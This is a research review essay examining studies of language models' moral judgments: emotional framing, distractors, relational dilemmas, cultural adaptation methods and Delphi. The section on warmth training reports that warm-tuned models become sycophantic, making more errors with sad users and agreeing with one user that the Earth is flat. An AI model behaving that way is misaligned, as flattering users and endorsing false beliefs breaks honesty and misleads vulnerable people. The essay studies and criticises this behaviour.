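In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of a set of one-sentence descriptions of things people had done, without changing the act. Most of their evidence comes from 4,678 situations in the Social Chemistry dataset, taken from r/AmITheAsshole. All involve norms that the dataset's crowd workers considered controversial or even less widely accepted.

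The researchers used six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) and six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion that the narrator might plausibly feel. It then added each emotion with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Out of anger", or an adverb such as "proudly", but was not allowed to explain why the narrator felt that way. One result was "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." Seven models rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

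Saim and Jiang repeated the experiment with 1,008 claims from the justice part of ETHICS, which come in groups of four. In one group, the speaker expects to be taken out to dinner by a boyfriend because it is their anniversary, because it is the speaker's birthday, because his brother has died, or because the speaker cheated on him. ETHICS labels the first two claims reasonable and the others unreasonable. Saim and Jiang gave all four claims the same pair of emotions and tested whether a model would rate the reasonable claims lower, on average, than the unreasonable ones.

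| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
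| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Changes in rating were measured on the forum situations, and reversals on the groups of claims. Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. The shifts were about as large on norms that most people share, so the effect wasn't limited to borderline cases.

The stronger models' ratings changed less on average, but individual ratings still moved. Gemini-3-Flash's average change was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. It often moved a rating by a point or so, but the increases and decreases cancelled out.

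A reversal means the order of two averages changed, which can happen without any single claim going from acceptable to unacceptable. If a model only added half a point for joy, the order would never reverse, since all four claims had the same emotion. So the emotion must have affected some claims more than others, unless the changes were random. Saim and Jiang don't report how often the order changes when a model rates the same claims twice with no emotion added, and reversal rates of 3% or 4% could easily be noise.

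A bigger problem is that the rating prompt strongly suggested that the ratings should differ. It presented all three versions of a situation, told the model to consider how much the emotions changed the situation's acceptability, and asked for a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. The shifts would probably be smaller if a user just mentioned a feeling in passing.

### How people responded to the same feelings

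Saim and Jiang conclude from a much smaller test that people don't show this pattern. Four annotators each rated all three versions of 100 situations, 1,200 ratings in total. On average, they rated a situation 0.20 points higher with a positive emotion and 0.25 points higher with a negative one. Only one annotator both raised ratings for positive emotions and lowered them for negative ones.

Four annotators are too few to show how people in general respond. Adding negative emotions changed their average ratings by −0.26, +0.08, +0.31 and +0.85, and without the last annotator the overall change would have been +0.04. The annotators did react to emotion, but they disagreed about what it implied. For sadness, one annotator's ratings barely changed while another's rose by about two points, and for anger the changes ranged from −1.1 to +0.6.

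This makes the human averages a poor target. A model that ignored emotion completely would have shifts of zero, which is closer to the two human averages than any of the seven models' shifts, but it would miss every case in which a feeling changed somebody's mind. Saim and Jiang also compare only the changes in ratings. They don't report whether a model's ratings of the emotional versions were further from people's than its ratings of the originals, so their results don't show whether emotion reduced agreement.

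Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is unpleasant, and relief often lowered them. When Saim and Jiang left out these two exceptions, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models.

Remorse had the same effect on all four annotators as on the models, probably because it shows that the narrator recognises a wrong, and people tend to be gentler with someone who does. Regret is a reason to think better of the person, though strictly speaking it doesn't make the act more acceptable. The models and the annotators may therefore both have been judging the narrator, as users of r/AmITheAsshole are asked to do.

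Relief is harder to interpret. Saim and Jiang suggest that it implies the narrator expected trouble and so knew the act was wrong. In the sentence about the internet, the relief could just as well mean that the parent is glad to have won.

### Whether the feeling matters to the case

Saim and Jiang describe the inserted feelings as not directly tied to the act, and they call the models' sensitivity to them a vulnerability. This seems wrong for many of their sentences, because a phrase like "out of compassion" states a motive, and most people think motives matter.

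If the daughter moved her father into a care home out of anger, she may have been punishing him, but if she acted out of fear, perhaps he had been falling at night. Feelings can also be evidence of harm, because a father who is terrified of care homes suffers more from the move than one who doesn't mind them. A judge who changed their verdict on learning any of this would be responding to evidence. But the daughter's disgust at a bad smell in her office when she phoned the care home would have no bearing on whether she did wrong.

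Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such irrelevant feelings in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and removed anything extreme enough to excuse a person from their usual duties. In one test, a model read about a picnic or a foul smell, then faced an unrelated moral choice described as happening "later". They tested the texts on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

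Some of the choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant texts lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right act by almost 30 percentage points compared with no added text. Compared with a *neutral* text, the drop was at most 9 points in any of the models, so most of Llama's change came from putting any text at all before the question. Saim and Jiang's experiment has no equivalent of the neutral text, so part of their effect might also come simply from adding words.

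Emotion seems to have mattered more when the models judged other people's behavior in 500 everyday situations. Gemma's probability of calling an act wrong was 53 points higher after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one. On 250 longer dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, the texts still shifted the models' verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

A foul smell shouldn't change whether an act is wrong, so these shifts are faults in the models. It is less clear whether they reduce agreement with people's judgments, because people may have the same fault. Shaw and colleagues didn't collect human judgments to compare with the models', but they cite older experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments.

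The smell and noise experiments were about the judge's own mood, as are Haidt's and Greene's claims about emotion. Saim and Jiang attributed the emotion to the narrator. Someone who reads that the daughter felt sad doesn't necessarily become sad, and may treat her sadness as one more fact about the case. Saim and Jiang interpret their results through affect-as-information theory, which holds that people consult their own feelings when they evaluate something. But their annotators, like the models, only read about feelings, which makes the comparison between people and models fairer but doesn't test the theory.

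Shaw and colleagues came closer to giving the model a mood, because their texts address it as "you", but they changed only its input. A model that has learned to associate unpleasant words with disapproval would behave this way whether or not it has moods.

### Feelings that models overlook

An earlier paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' answers with the forum's.

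In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asks her older sister to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. The older sister refuses because she thinks the 18-year-old needs to learn to talk to people. The forum's top comment furiously blames the older sister, arguing that a lesson in confidence can wait until the stakes are lower than a possible pregnancy. Claude Haiku's response excused her as a caring sibling who wanted her sister to grow. Most of the models' responses weighed support against independence without treating the need for emergency contraception as significant.

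Sachdeva and van Nuenen base their claim that models miss emotional cues on this one post, which they picked because it was short and had produced five different verdicts. They ask for further work on whether the pattern holds elsewhere, but Saim and Jiang cite the paper as having found that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on. Three of the seven models did blame the sister, although one of them, Gemma 7B, also blamed the 18-year-old. GPT-3.5 mentioned the 18-year-old's vulnerable situation, and Llama 2 7B called for more empathy (although it blamed 79% of all posters, so its agreement here means little). The missed detail also may not be an emotional cue, since the top comment is mainly about the harm an unwanted pregnancy would do to the 18-year-old's life.

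Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the models' explanations and in the forum's top comments. The comments mentioned feelings more often than the models did, while the models tended to mention fairness more often. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and the commenters all excused the poster much less often when they mentioned feelings. A model that considered feelings more often might blame more posters, but this is only a correlation. Posts in which somebody gets hurt are likely to produce both more talk of feelings and more blame.

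The two findings are compatible, because a model could easily overreact to a named emotion and miss an implied one. Saim and Jiang measured the effect of naming an emotion at the start of a short sentence. In the contraception post, nobody says that the younger sister is frightened of being pregnant, so the reader has to infer it. If models do treat the two kinds of cue differently, adding "I feel guilty" to the daughter's story would be a poor test of emotional understanding. It would be better to add that she drives past the care home twice a day and can't bring herself to go in. However, neither pair of researchers tested both kinds of cue on the same models, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models all date from early 2024 or before.

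### Varying how close people are

Earp and colleagues found that people's expectations of a relationship predict how wrong they consider an act within it. A model that responded to relationships as people do should therefore agree more with their moral judgments when it is told who is involved.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim et al., 2026) varies the relationship between a witness and a culprit while keeping the rest of the case fixed. The witness sees a fraud, a burglary or an assault committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each crime has four levels of severity. The fraud ranges from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you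 report it?" With several wordings for each case, there were 1,296 prompts.

All six models nearly always answered that reporting the crime was right. For each model, the median rate across the 16 combinations of closeness and severity was above 0.9. They predicted that people would report much less often, at a rate of around 0.5 on average, and this rate fell as the culprit became closer to the witness. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who has burgled a house, but that people don't, because loyalty overrides the impulse to report. When asked what they would do themselves, the models answered that they would report the crime more than 90% of the time on average, in line with their moral judgments.

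It is consistent to believe that people should report their brothers and that most of them won't. Kim and colleagues call this an inconsistency, and they worry that models recognise the pull of loyalty but ignore it in their decisions. Yet they also cite research in which people's views of what is right differ from their predictions of what others will do.

The question about the model's own decision also has a problem. The model is asked whether "you" report the crime, but the culprit is the *witness's* parent or friend. The prompt gives the model no tie to the culprit, so there is little reason for loyalty to affect its answer. A prompt that began "You see your brother break into a house" would have been a better test.

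To see which values lay behind the answers, Kim and colleagues counted words from a moral dictionary in the models' explanations. Words about loyalty became more common as the relationship with the culprit became closer. This is partly because the dictionary's loyalty words include "family" and "kin", which a model will naturally use when the culprit is a relative. Its fairness words likewise include "theft" and "fraud", which naturally appear in cases about those crimes. A trained classifier that doesn't count words produced similar patterns, which gives the results some support, though mentions of the relationship or the crime could influence it too.

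The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. In another test, four versions of the open model OLMo predicted reporting rates ranging from 0.11 to 0.78. One version predicted that people report crimes more often (0.75) than it judged reporting to be right (0.58).

The study doesn't have enough human data to support conclusions about agreement. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and all four gave the same answer in 61% of them. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they hired the annotators and in another that the annotators were on the research team. They also list the lack of human responses to their scenarios as a limitation.

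It is also unclear what the annotators' answers measure. According to the paper, they decided whether each case *should* be reported, but Kim and colleagues compare those answers with the models' predictions of what people *do*. The correlations were high, between 0.76 and 0.94, and the average error was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the annotators did answer the "should" question, this would suggest that closeness affects people's moral judgments in much the way models predict it affects behavior, and that the models' own moral judgments are too strict about friends and family. This is only a possibility, because there were four annotators and it is uncertain which question they answered.

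Dilemmas about reporting a crime may also be poorly suited to showing the benefits of relational reasoning. Most people probably think serious crimes should be reported whoever commits them, so closeness would make little difference to their judgments. The daughter's case is different, because there would be hardly any dilemma about taking the man in if he were not her father.

### Training a model to be warm

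Training can change how a model responds to everyone, whereas adding a feeling or a relationship changes one case at a time. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to reply more warmly and found that the models made more mistakes.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models came across as warmer.

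The warm models and the originals then answered questions with known answers. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average.)

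The gap was larger when users seemed vulnerable. When users expressed sadness along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap was only 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits, by adding a user's wrong belief to the question. In their illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion.

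The study controlled well for other explanations. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the damage. The warm models gave shorter answers, but the average effect fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length. They also scored about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

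Simply *telling* a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. This is relevant to care-ethics prompts because they also mention empathy, though they ask the model to reason about the people in the case, not to be nice to the user.

That difference limits what the experiment implies for emotional training in general. The paper's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), described the trained style as empathetic, but the published version defines warmth as the degree to which a reply leads users to infer good intentions. A model can give that impression without considering what the father needs or what his daughter can manage. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test training on careful reasoning about everyone's feelings, which might have quite different effects.

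They also didn't measure agreement on moral judgments. Their main tasks have correct answers, so a model that agrees the Earth is flat is wrong in a way that a model that sides with the daughter is not. They do report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. This is worrying because people who ask whether they did wrong are often upset and hint at the answer they want, and the warm models did worst with sad users and with users who had already stated a belief. Sycophancy is also a concern when developers reward models for moral argument.

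Measured agreement might hide the problem, since a model warm enough to excuse every poster would match the forum's verdict on 76% of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's posts. A fairer test would measure agreement separately for the posters whom most people blamed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also suggest retelling each dilemma from the other party's point of view. This would show whether a model agrees with whoever is speaking, for example by telling the daughter that she did nothing wrong and then telling her father that she wronged him.

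Ibrahim and colleagues think warmth and accuracy might be compatible if the training data included warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. For moral advice, the data would need examples of someone kindly telling a user that most people would think she was in the wrong.

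## Adapting ethical reasoning to a culture or community

Care-ethics prompts and warmth training are the same for every user. Researchers have also tried to fit a model's reasoning to the people concerned by telling it which country they come from, giving it their values, or letting it choose moral theories that suit the case. Most of these methods bring models somewhat closer to the answers counted as correct, but some of the gains have little to do with culture, and the largest concerns a single internet forum.

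### Naming the country

The simplest method is to mention a country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested three ways of doing so on four recent models. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 country-language pairs, such as Jordan and Arabic or Kenya and English. In one prompt, the user says "I am from Jordan." A second tells the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and a third asks how someone from Jordan would answer. For comparison, they asked each question in the local language without naming a country.

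They scored each prompt by its gain, which is how much it reduced the distance (on a scale of 0 to 1) between the model's answers and the country's. The baseline was the model's answer in English with no country mentioned.

| Model | Local language only | User names their country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
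| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best, except with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it did no better than role-play. It cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini improved slightly more, but its result excludes the 21% of questions that it declined to answer or hedged on. Every prompt also told the model to pick the option closest to its own view if it was unsure, which fits poorly with a request for a prediction and may have reduced these gains.

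The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which a user says where they are from, had little effect. It isn't clear that it should have had more, since, as Wedgwood and colleagues point out, that user hasn't asked for an answer tailored to their country. A model can also correctly predict how people in a country would judge a case without agreeing with them.

The scores provide little information about disagreement within a country. The study's 21,008 answers amount to one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, and a single answer can't represent the differing views of a divided population. The scores therefore work much like a measure of agreement with each country's majority.

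Gains were largest where countries differ most visibly. When asked to predict people's answers, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science but only 0.076 on the 24 questions about morality and worldview. Three of the four models did best on Jordan, and all four did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle broad contrasts between countries more easily than subtle ones. Models built for a particular region didn't do better. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when asked to predict them, though it is much smaller than the four main models.

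In an earlier method, Choenni and Shutova (2025, *Self-Alignment*) show a model five survey questions, each with the answer most people in a country gave, before asking it a new one. Without these examples, Llama 3 8B failed at least once to match the American majority on 117 of 237 questions, each asked ten times in English. It matched more often on 73% of those 117 when given the examples.

The method worked best when the examples shared wording with the new question, which may give away much of the answer. A model that has just read that friends are important to most Americans can easily guess what they think of family. The 73% excludes questions that the model already answered correctly every time, so it doesn't count any that the model got wrong after seeing the examples. Some of the 117 would probably have improved by chance on a second attempt.

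### A panel of simulated people

A country label prompts the model to give one point of view. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCA, a method that tries to account for disagreement within a country without changing the model's parameters. DISCA presents each dilemma to the model under four personas based on World Values Survey data: the country's young, middle-aged and older adults, and its population as a whole. It then measures how strongly the model favors each option under each persona.

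The idea is to trust the personas less when they disagree. Suppose the model's default answer is a distance $\Delta_h$ from the country's true preference, and the answers of $N$ personas scatter around that preference with variance $\tau^2$. The best fraction of the way to move towards the personas' average is then

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\Delta_h^2}{\Delta_h^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

If $\Delta_h$ is 1, $\tau^2$ is 4 and there are four personas, the model should move halfway. If the personas agree perfectly, it should move all the way.

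This result depends on the assumption that the personas' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because the same model plays all four. If the model has a stereotype of Vietnam, all four Vietnamese personas may repeat it, and their agreement would make the mistake look reliable.

Since nobody knows $\Delta_h$ in practice, DISCA uses a substitute. It starts near the personas' average and searches for a nearby answer that none of them would strongly oppose. It runs this search twice, and the more the two results differ, the less of the adjustment it keeps. Finally, it blends the answer with a running average of its earlier answers for the same country:

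$$\delta_{\text{final}} = a_t\, d_c + (1-a_t)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the answer for the current dilemma, $d_c$ is the running average, and $a_t$ is a weight that grows as the model works through the dilemmas.

The main test used the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas, 20 countries and seven open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The misalignment score, which Jin and colleagues also used for their translated trolley problems, fell by 10–24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, improved from 0.454 to 0.346. Giving Phi-4 a paragraph about the country's values instead lowered its score only to 0.452.

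The team recorded every stage, so they could tell that most of the gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average. Disagreement, the idea behind the method, did not help, and removing the search and its adjustment altogether slightly improved the average score for all seven models.

The running average can improve a model's misalignment score even when its preferences don't correlate with people's. By the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, the average has a weight of 0.93 and mixes all six kinds of choice. A decision between a person and a pet then depends mostly on earlier decisions, including ones about age and fitness. This makes the model's answers less extreme and more alike, which improves the score because people's preferences in the game are mostly moderate. Llama 3.3 70B's score improved by 21%, but the correlation between its six preferences and people's was −0.01.

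A more direct check is to give the method personas from the wrong country. For Qwen2.5-7B, DISCA reduced misalignment from 0.449 to 0.356, and using personas from a random or very different country reduced that gain by only 0.001 to 0.003. The choice of country therefore accounted for almost none of the gain. For Qwen2.5-14B the loss was larger, about 0.02 of a 0.07 gain. But when the team measured the 14B model's default answers in the same run as the personas, the gain shrank to 0.008, and only 10 of the 20 countries improved.

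### Values taken from people's own reasons

Dynamic Moral Profiling fits a model to a community by using the reasons its members give. Russo and colleagues developed it to close the gap they had found between models and users of r/AmITheAsshole. They had already labelled the users' rationales with 60 values, so they could count how often each value came up, both overall and within topics. They write the values for a topic $t$ as

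$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

where $G_0$ is how common each value is overall. A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of shares that add up to one, and $\alpha$ controls how closely a topic's shares follow the overall ones.

For every human verdict on a dilemma, the method draws a profile of a few weighted values and prompts the model to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile. In the daughter's case, the profile might be family, responsibility and care in one run, and autonomy, self-reliance and well-being in another. The profiles contain no verdicts, but different profiles can lead the model to different verdicts, so the split in its answers may be closer to the split in people's.

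Russo and colleagues report a 64.3% improvement, which is the relative fall in the average gap between how often people and models find an act acceptable. The gap fell from 22 percentage points, for the pooled answers of all the models, to 8. The 64.3% doesn't mean that the model gave the majority's verdict that much more often.

The team built the profiles for this test by counting values across all the rationales in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, including those about the dilemmas they then tested. This overlap is less serious than it would be if the profiles included verdicts, because knowing which values people mention in family disputes doesn't reveal whom they blamed in a particular dispute.

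The choice of $\alpha$ may matter more. The average gap was 18.2 points with $\alpha$ at 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50. The headline result uses 10, and the paper doesn't report using separate data to choose it. If the team picked the best of the five after seeing these scores, the 8-point gap is probably too optimistic.

The published version adds a test on 300 further dilemmas from the forum, which the 2025 preprint lacked. This test is fairer because the team hadn't used these dilemmas to construct the list of values, though they don't say explicitly whether the new comments contributed to the topic profiles. The gap fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% reduction. This is still a large improvement, and it is the better estimate of what the method can do on new cases from the same forum, but it isn't evidence about other communities.

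On the most divided dilemmas, the gap reportedly fell from 31 points to 5. The 5-point gap is hard to explain because, with about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right odds would be about 7 points off by chance. The team may have pooled several repetitions, which would reduce the effect of chance, but they don't report doing so for this result.

It is also uncertain how much the content of the profiles matters, because any method that changes the prompt from run to run could make a model less one-sided. Profiles drawn in the same way from the six moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough, but six broad categories allow less variety than 60 values. Profiles from the wrong topic, or with values chosen at random, would have been a better control.

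Since most users see only one reply, Russo and colleagues also had a model combine several profiles into a single answer. A hundred people compared these answers with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. They rated the combined answers as reflecting more perspectives, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant. But with 500 comparisons, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

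### Letting the model choose its moral grounds

Dynamic Moral Profiling requires thousands of comments from the community it imitates. MET, which Lee and colleagues released in July 2026, works without such comments because the model itself selects moral ideas that suit the case and the language.

The 37 grounds on its list fall into six groups:

- seven sources of moral authority, such as institutions, agreement or human nature
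- four value systems
- eight ethical theories, including care ethics
- six reasoning strategies, such as weighing harms and benefits
- seven ways of handling conflicts, such as imagining an impartial spectator
- five responses to moral uncertainty, such as choosing the least harmful outcome

The model chooses from the same 18 value systems, theories and strategies that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, but here it can combine them differently for each case. It first reads the case and the list, in the user's language, and selects the items that seem relevant. A second prompt gives it those items and asks for reasoning and an answer. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a word in the user's language, such as "Primero" in Spanish, so that it continues in that language.

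In one English example, a fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and an ethics commission reprimanded him. The task is to determine whether a character who values ethical conduct in public service, but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, would find punishing him acceptable. The model selected ten grounds but explicitly used only two, both about duty and institutions, and answered yes. The recorded answer is "ambiguous" because the character is equally committed to forgiveness.

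MET-D adds training to make the model use more of the grounds it selects. The researchers had Qwen3-32B write 500 dilemmas in each of six languages, based on values from the World Values Survey's questions. Each dilemma came with five characters whose priorities imply an answer of yes, no or ambiguous. The model being trained then selected grounds, reasoned and answered. The researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the expected answer, balanced it across answers and languages, and fine-tuned the model on it. At test time, the original model selects the grounds and the trained one reasons from them.

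The model produces its own reasoning, but a larger model wrote the cases and the characters that determine the answers. Lee and colleagues nonetheless say that their approach requires no external supervision.

They tested three small models on three sets of cases. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives each possible answer equal weight. Each cell shows the change from the untrained model without grounds, first for the MET prompt alone and then for MET-D.

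| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCLASH (described characters, six languages) | −0.06, +3.99 | +0.59, +3.34 | −3.84, +3.80 |
| Rule-breaking cases, four languages | +4.11, +5.17 | −1.16, +4.37 | −0.11, +3.15 |
| *MoCa* (English) | −1.64, +3.53 | −0.80, +1.37 | −6.43, −5.06 |
| Average | +0.81, +4.23 | −0.46, +3.02 | −3.46, +0.63 |

(Gemma's scores for the separate languages imply changes of about +1.0 and +4.5 on the rule-breaking cases, so its averages may be slightly too low.)

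The prompt alone helped one model a little, made almost no difference to another and made the third worse. With training, all three improved on average. Training without verifiable answers left Qwen3-4B's average on MCLASH unchanged, which suggests that keeping only correct reasoning was important. The grounds also helped. The original model scored 58.8 on MCLASH, while the trained model scored 61.4 without the grounds and 62.8 with them.

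But part of this gain only makes up for a loss that the experiment's set-up caused. Making the untrained Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language lowered its MCLASH score by 2.2 points, averaged over the five languages other than English. The main comparison uses this weakened version as its baseline, and MET-D scored 4.2 points above it in those languages. MET-D scored only 2.0 points above the untrained model left to reason in any language. The training still has a practical benefit, because a Korean user can check reasoning written in Korean.

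### What counts as a correct answer for MET

The correct answers in MCLASH follow from the described character's values, so a higher score does not show better agreement with any surveyed population. For example, if a character puts duty to parents above a career, then from that character's perspective a daughter who chose her career over her parents did wrong. A model can work this out without knowing what people in Korea think.

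The cultural adaptation changes the setting of the cases but not the expected answers. Qwen3-32B rewrote English cases for the other languages, so Amazon might become Naver or Kakao in Korean, and native speakers checked the results. The instructions required it to preserve the values in conflict, and the characters kept the same priorities. A model would therefore lose points if it judged the Korean version by typically Korean values where these differed from the character's.

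The rule-breaking cases include human verdicts, but they are translations of cases about queues and swimming pools that Americans judged for Jin and colleagues. A better score in Hindi therefore means closer agreement with Americans. *MoCa* also includes human verdicts, and records disagreement among them, but it is only in English, and the gains were smallest on it. Qwen3-4B rose from 45% to 57% correct on *MoCa*'s ambiguous cases but fell from 46% to 37% on the clear ones, so it may just have become more likely to call a case ambiguous.

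Lee and colleagues do see cultural differences in which grounds helped. Using grounds added 11.8 points on Spanish-language cases for which the model had selected "relation-based authority", and they link this gain to the importance of family in Latin cultures. But the prompt describes this ground as appealing to shared commitments and collective endorsement, and doesn't mention family. The comparison also seems to remove all the selected grounds at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one.

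Other results count against the cultural reading. When Qwen3-4B selected grounds again with a different random seed, Cohen's kappa between the two selections was 0.47, and between different models it was only 0.26. The theory a Korean user gets therefore depends partly on the random seed and the choice of model. When the models were trained on one language at a time, training on Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi improved Korean by the same amount, but Korean and Chinese hardly helped each other. Lee and colleagues conclude that these gains follow similarities between languages rather than cultures.

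### Stereotypes and disagreement within a country

Knowing someone's country reveals little about their individual moral views. A Dutch person may belong to the minority in the Netherlands who believe in a duty to care for ageing parents, and a model that treats her as typically Dutch will misjudge what matters to her. Critics object that country labels encourage stereotypes and hide disagreement within a country.

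The country-prompt results give some support to the first half of the objection. Models did best on obvious differences such as religion, as one would expect if they relied on broad generalisations. They also made confident-looking mistakes. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions compared with people in other countries, failed to predict the high trust reported in China, and predicted more optimism about science in Argentina and Colombia than people there expressed. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which country prompts produced stereotyped justifications, and warn against treating a shift towards a survey average as an accurate picture of the people surveyed.

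*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were told to answer as people from a country, their answers varied much less than those of real respondents.

Defenders of adaptation can reply that leaving out the country isn't neutral. In the same research, models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell in the Catholic European part of a widely used map of cultural values. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's position, though not far enough. A Mongolian user who gets no adaptation may therefore get answers based on European assumptions. This is a good reason to try to adapt, but it doesn't show that naming the country is the right way to do it.

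Another reply is to represent the variety within a country. The calibrated personas draw on differences between survey respondents, and *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests narrower identities such as "Chinese, Buddhist". Smaller groups should make crude generalisations less likely, but Chinese Buddhists also disagree with one another. How a method combines different answers matters too. DISCA merges answers from three age groups, and on the two Qwen2.5 models, at least one persona was worse off by its internal measure in just over half of the dilemmas. Dao-Sy and colleagues accept that the method can still encode a harmful majority view.

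They also say that a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality, and should use their stated preferences where it can. MET-D is more promising for this than for matching cultures, because MCLASH tests whether a model can reason from the values of a described individual. The daughter could explain what she and her father believe about family and work without mentioning her country. But a model that reasons only from her values may tell her what she already thinks.

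A model could also keep its prediction of how others will judge a decision separate from its advice. If the daughter asks how her father's neighbors in Georgia will see her decision, the country is relevant, and a forecast that mentions the likely dissenters would answer her question. If she asks whether she did wrong, she can weigh the same forecast and may reasonably decide that the neighbors are mistaken.

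## Training on people's moral verdicts and ratings

Training on people's moral judgments can teach a model something new, whereas prompts about a country or culture can only draw on what it has already learned. Some researchers train models on verdicts about particular acts, and others on people's ratings of models' replies. Adding more verdicts raises agreement with the people who gave them, though most of the improvement comes from the first verdicts added. It is much less clear whether data from more kinds of people raises agreement with those people, because hardly anyone has tested the resulting models on moral cases.

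### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Its developers took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained to answer common-sense questions and fine-tuned it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). The judgments came mostly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

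People gave fewer verdicts than that figure suggests, because the team repackaged existing datasets, mainly Social Chemistry, and often made several training examples from one judgment. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement for Delphi to affirm, then replaced "kind" with "rude" to make one for it to reject.

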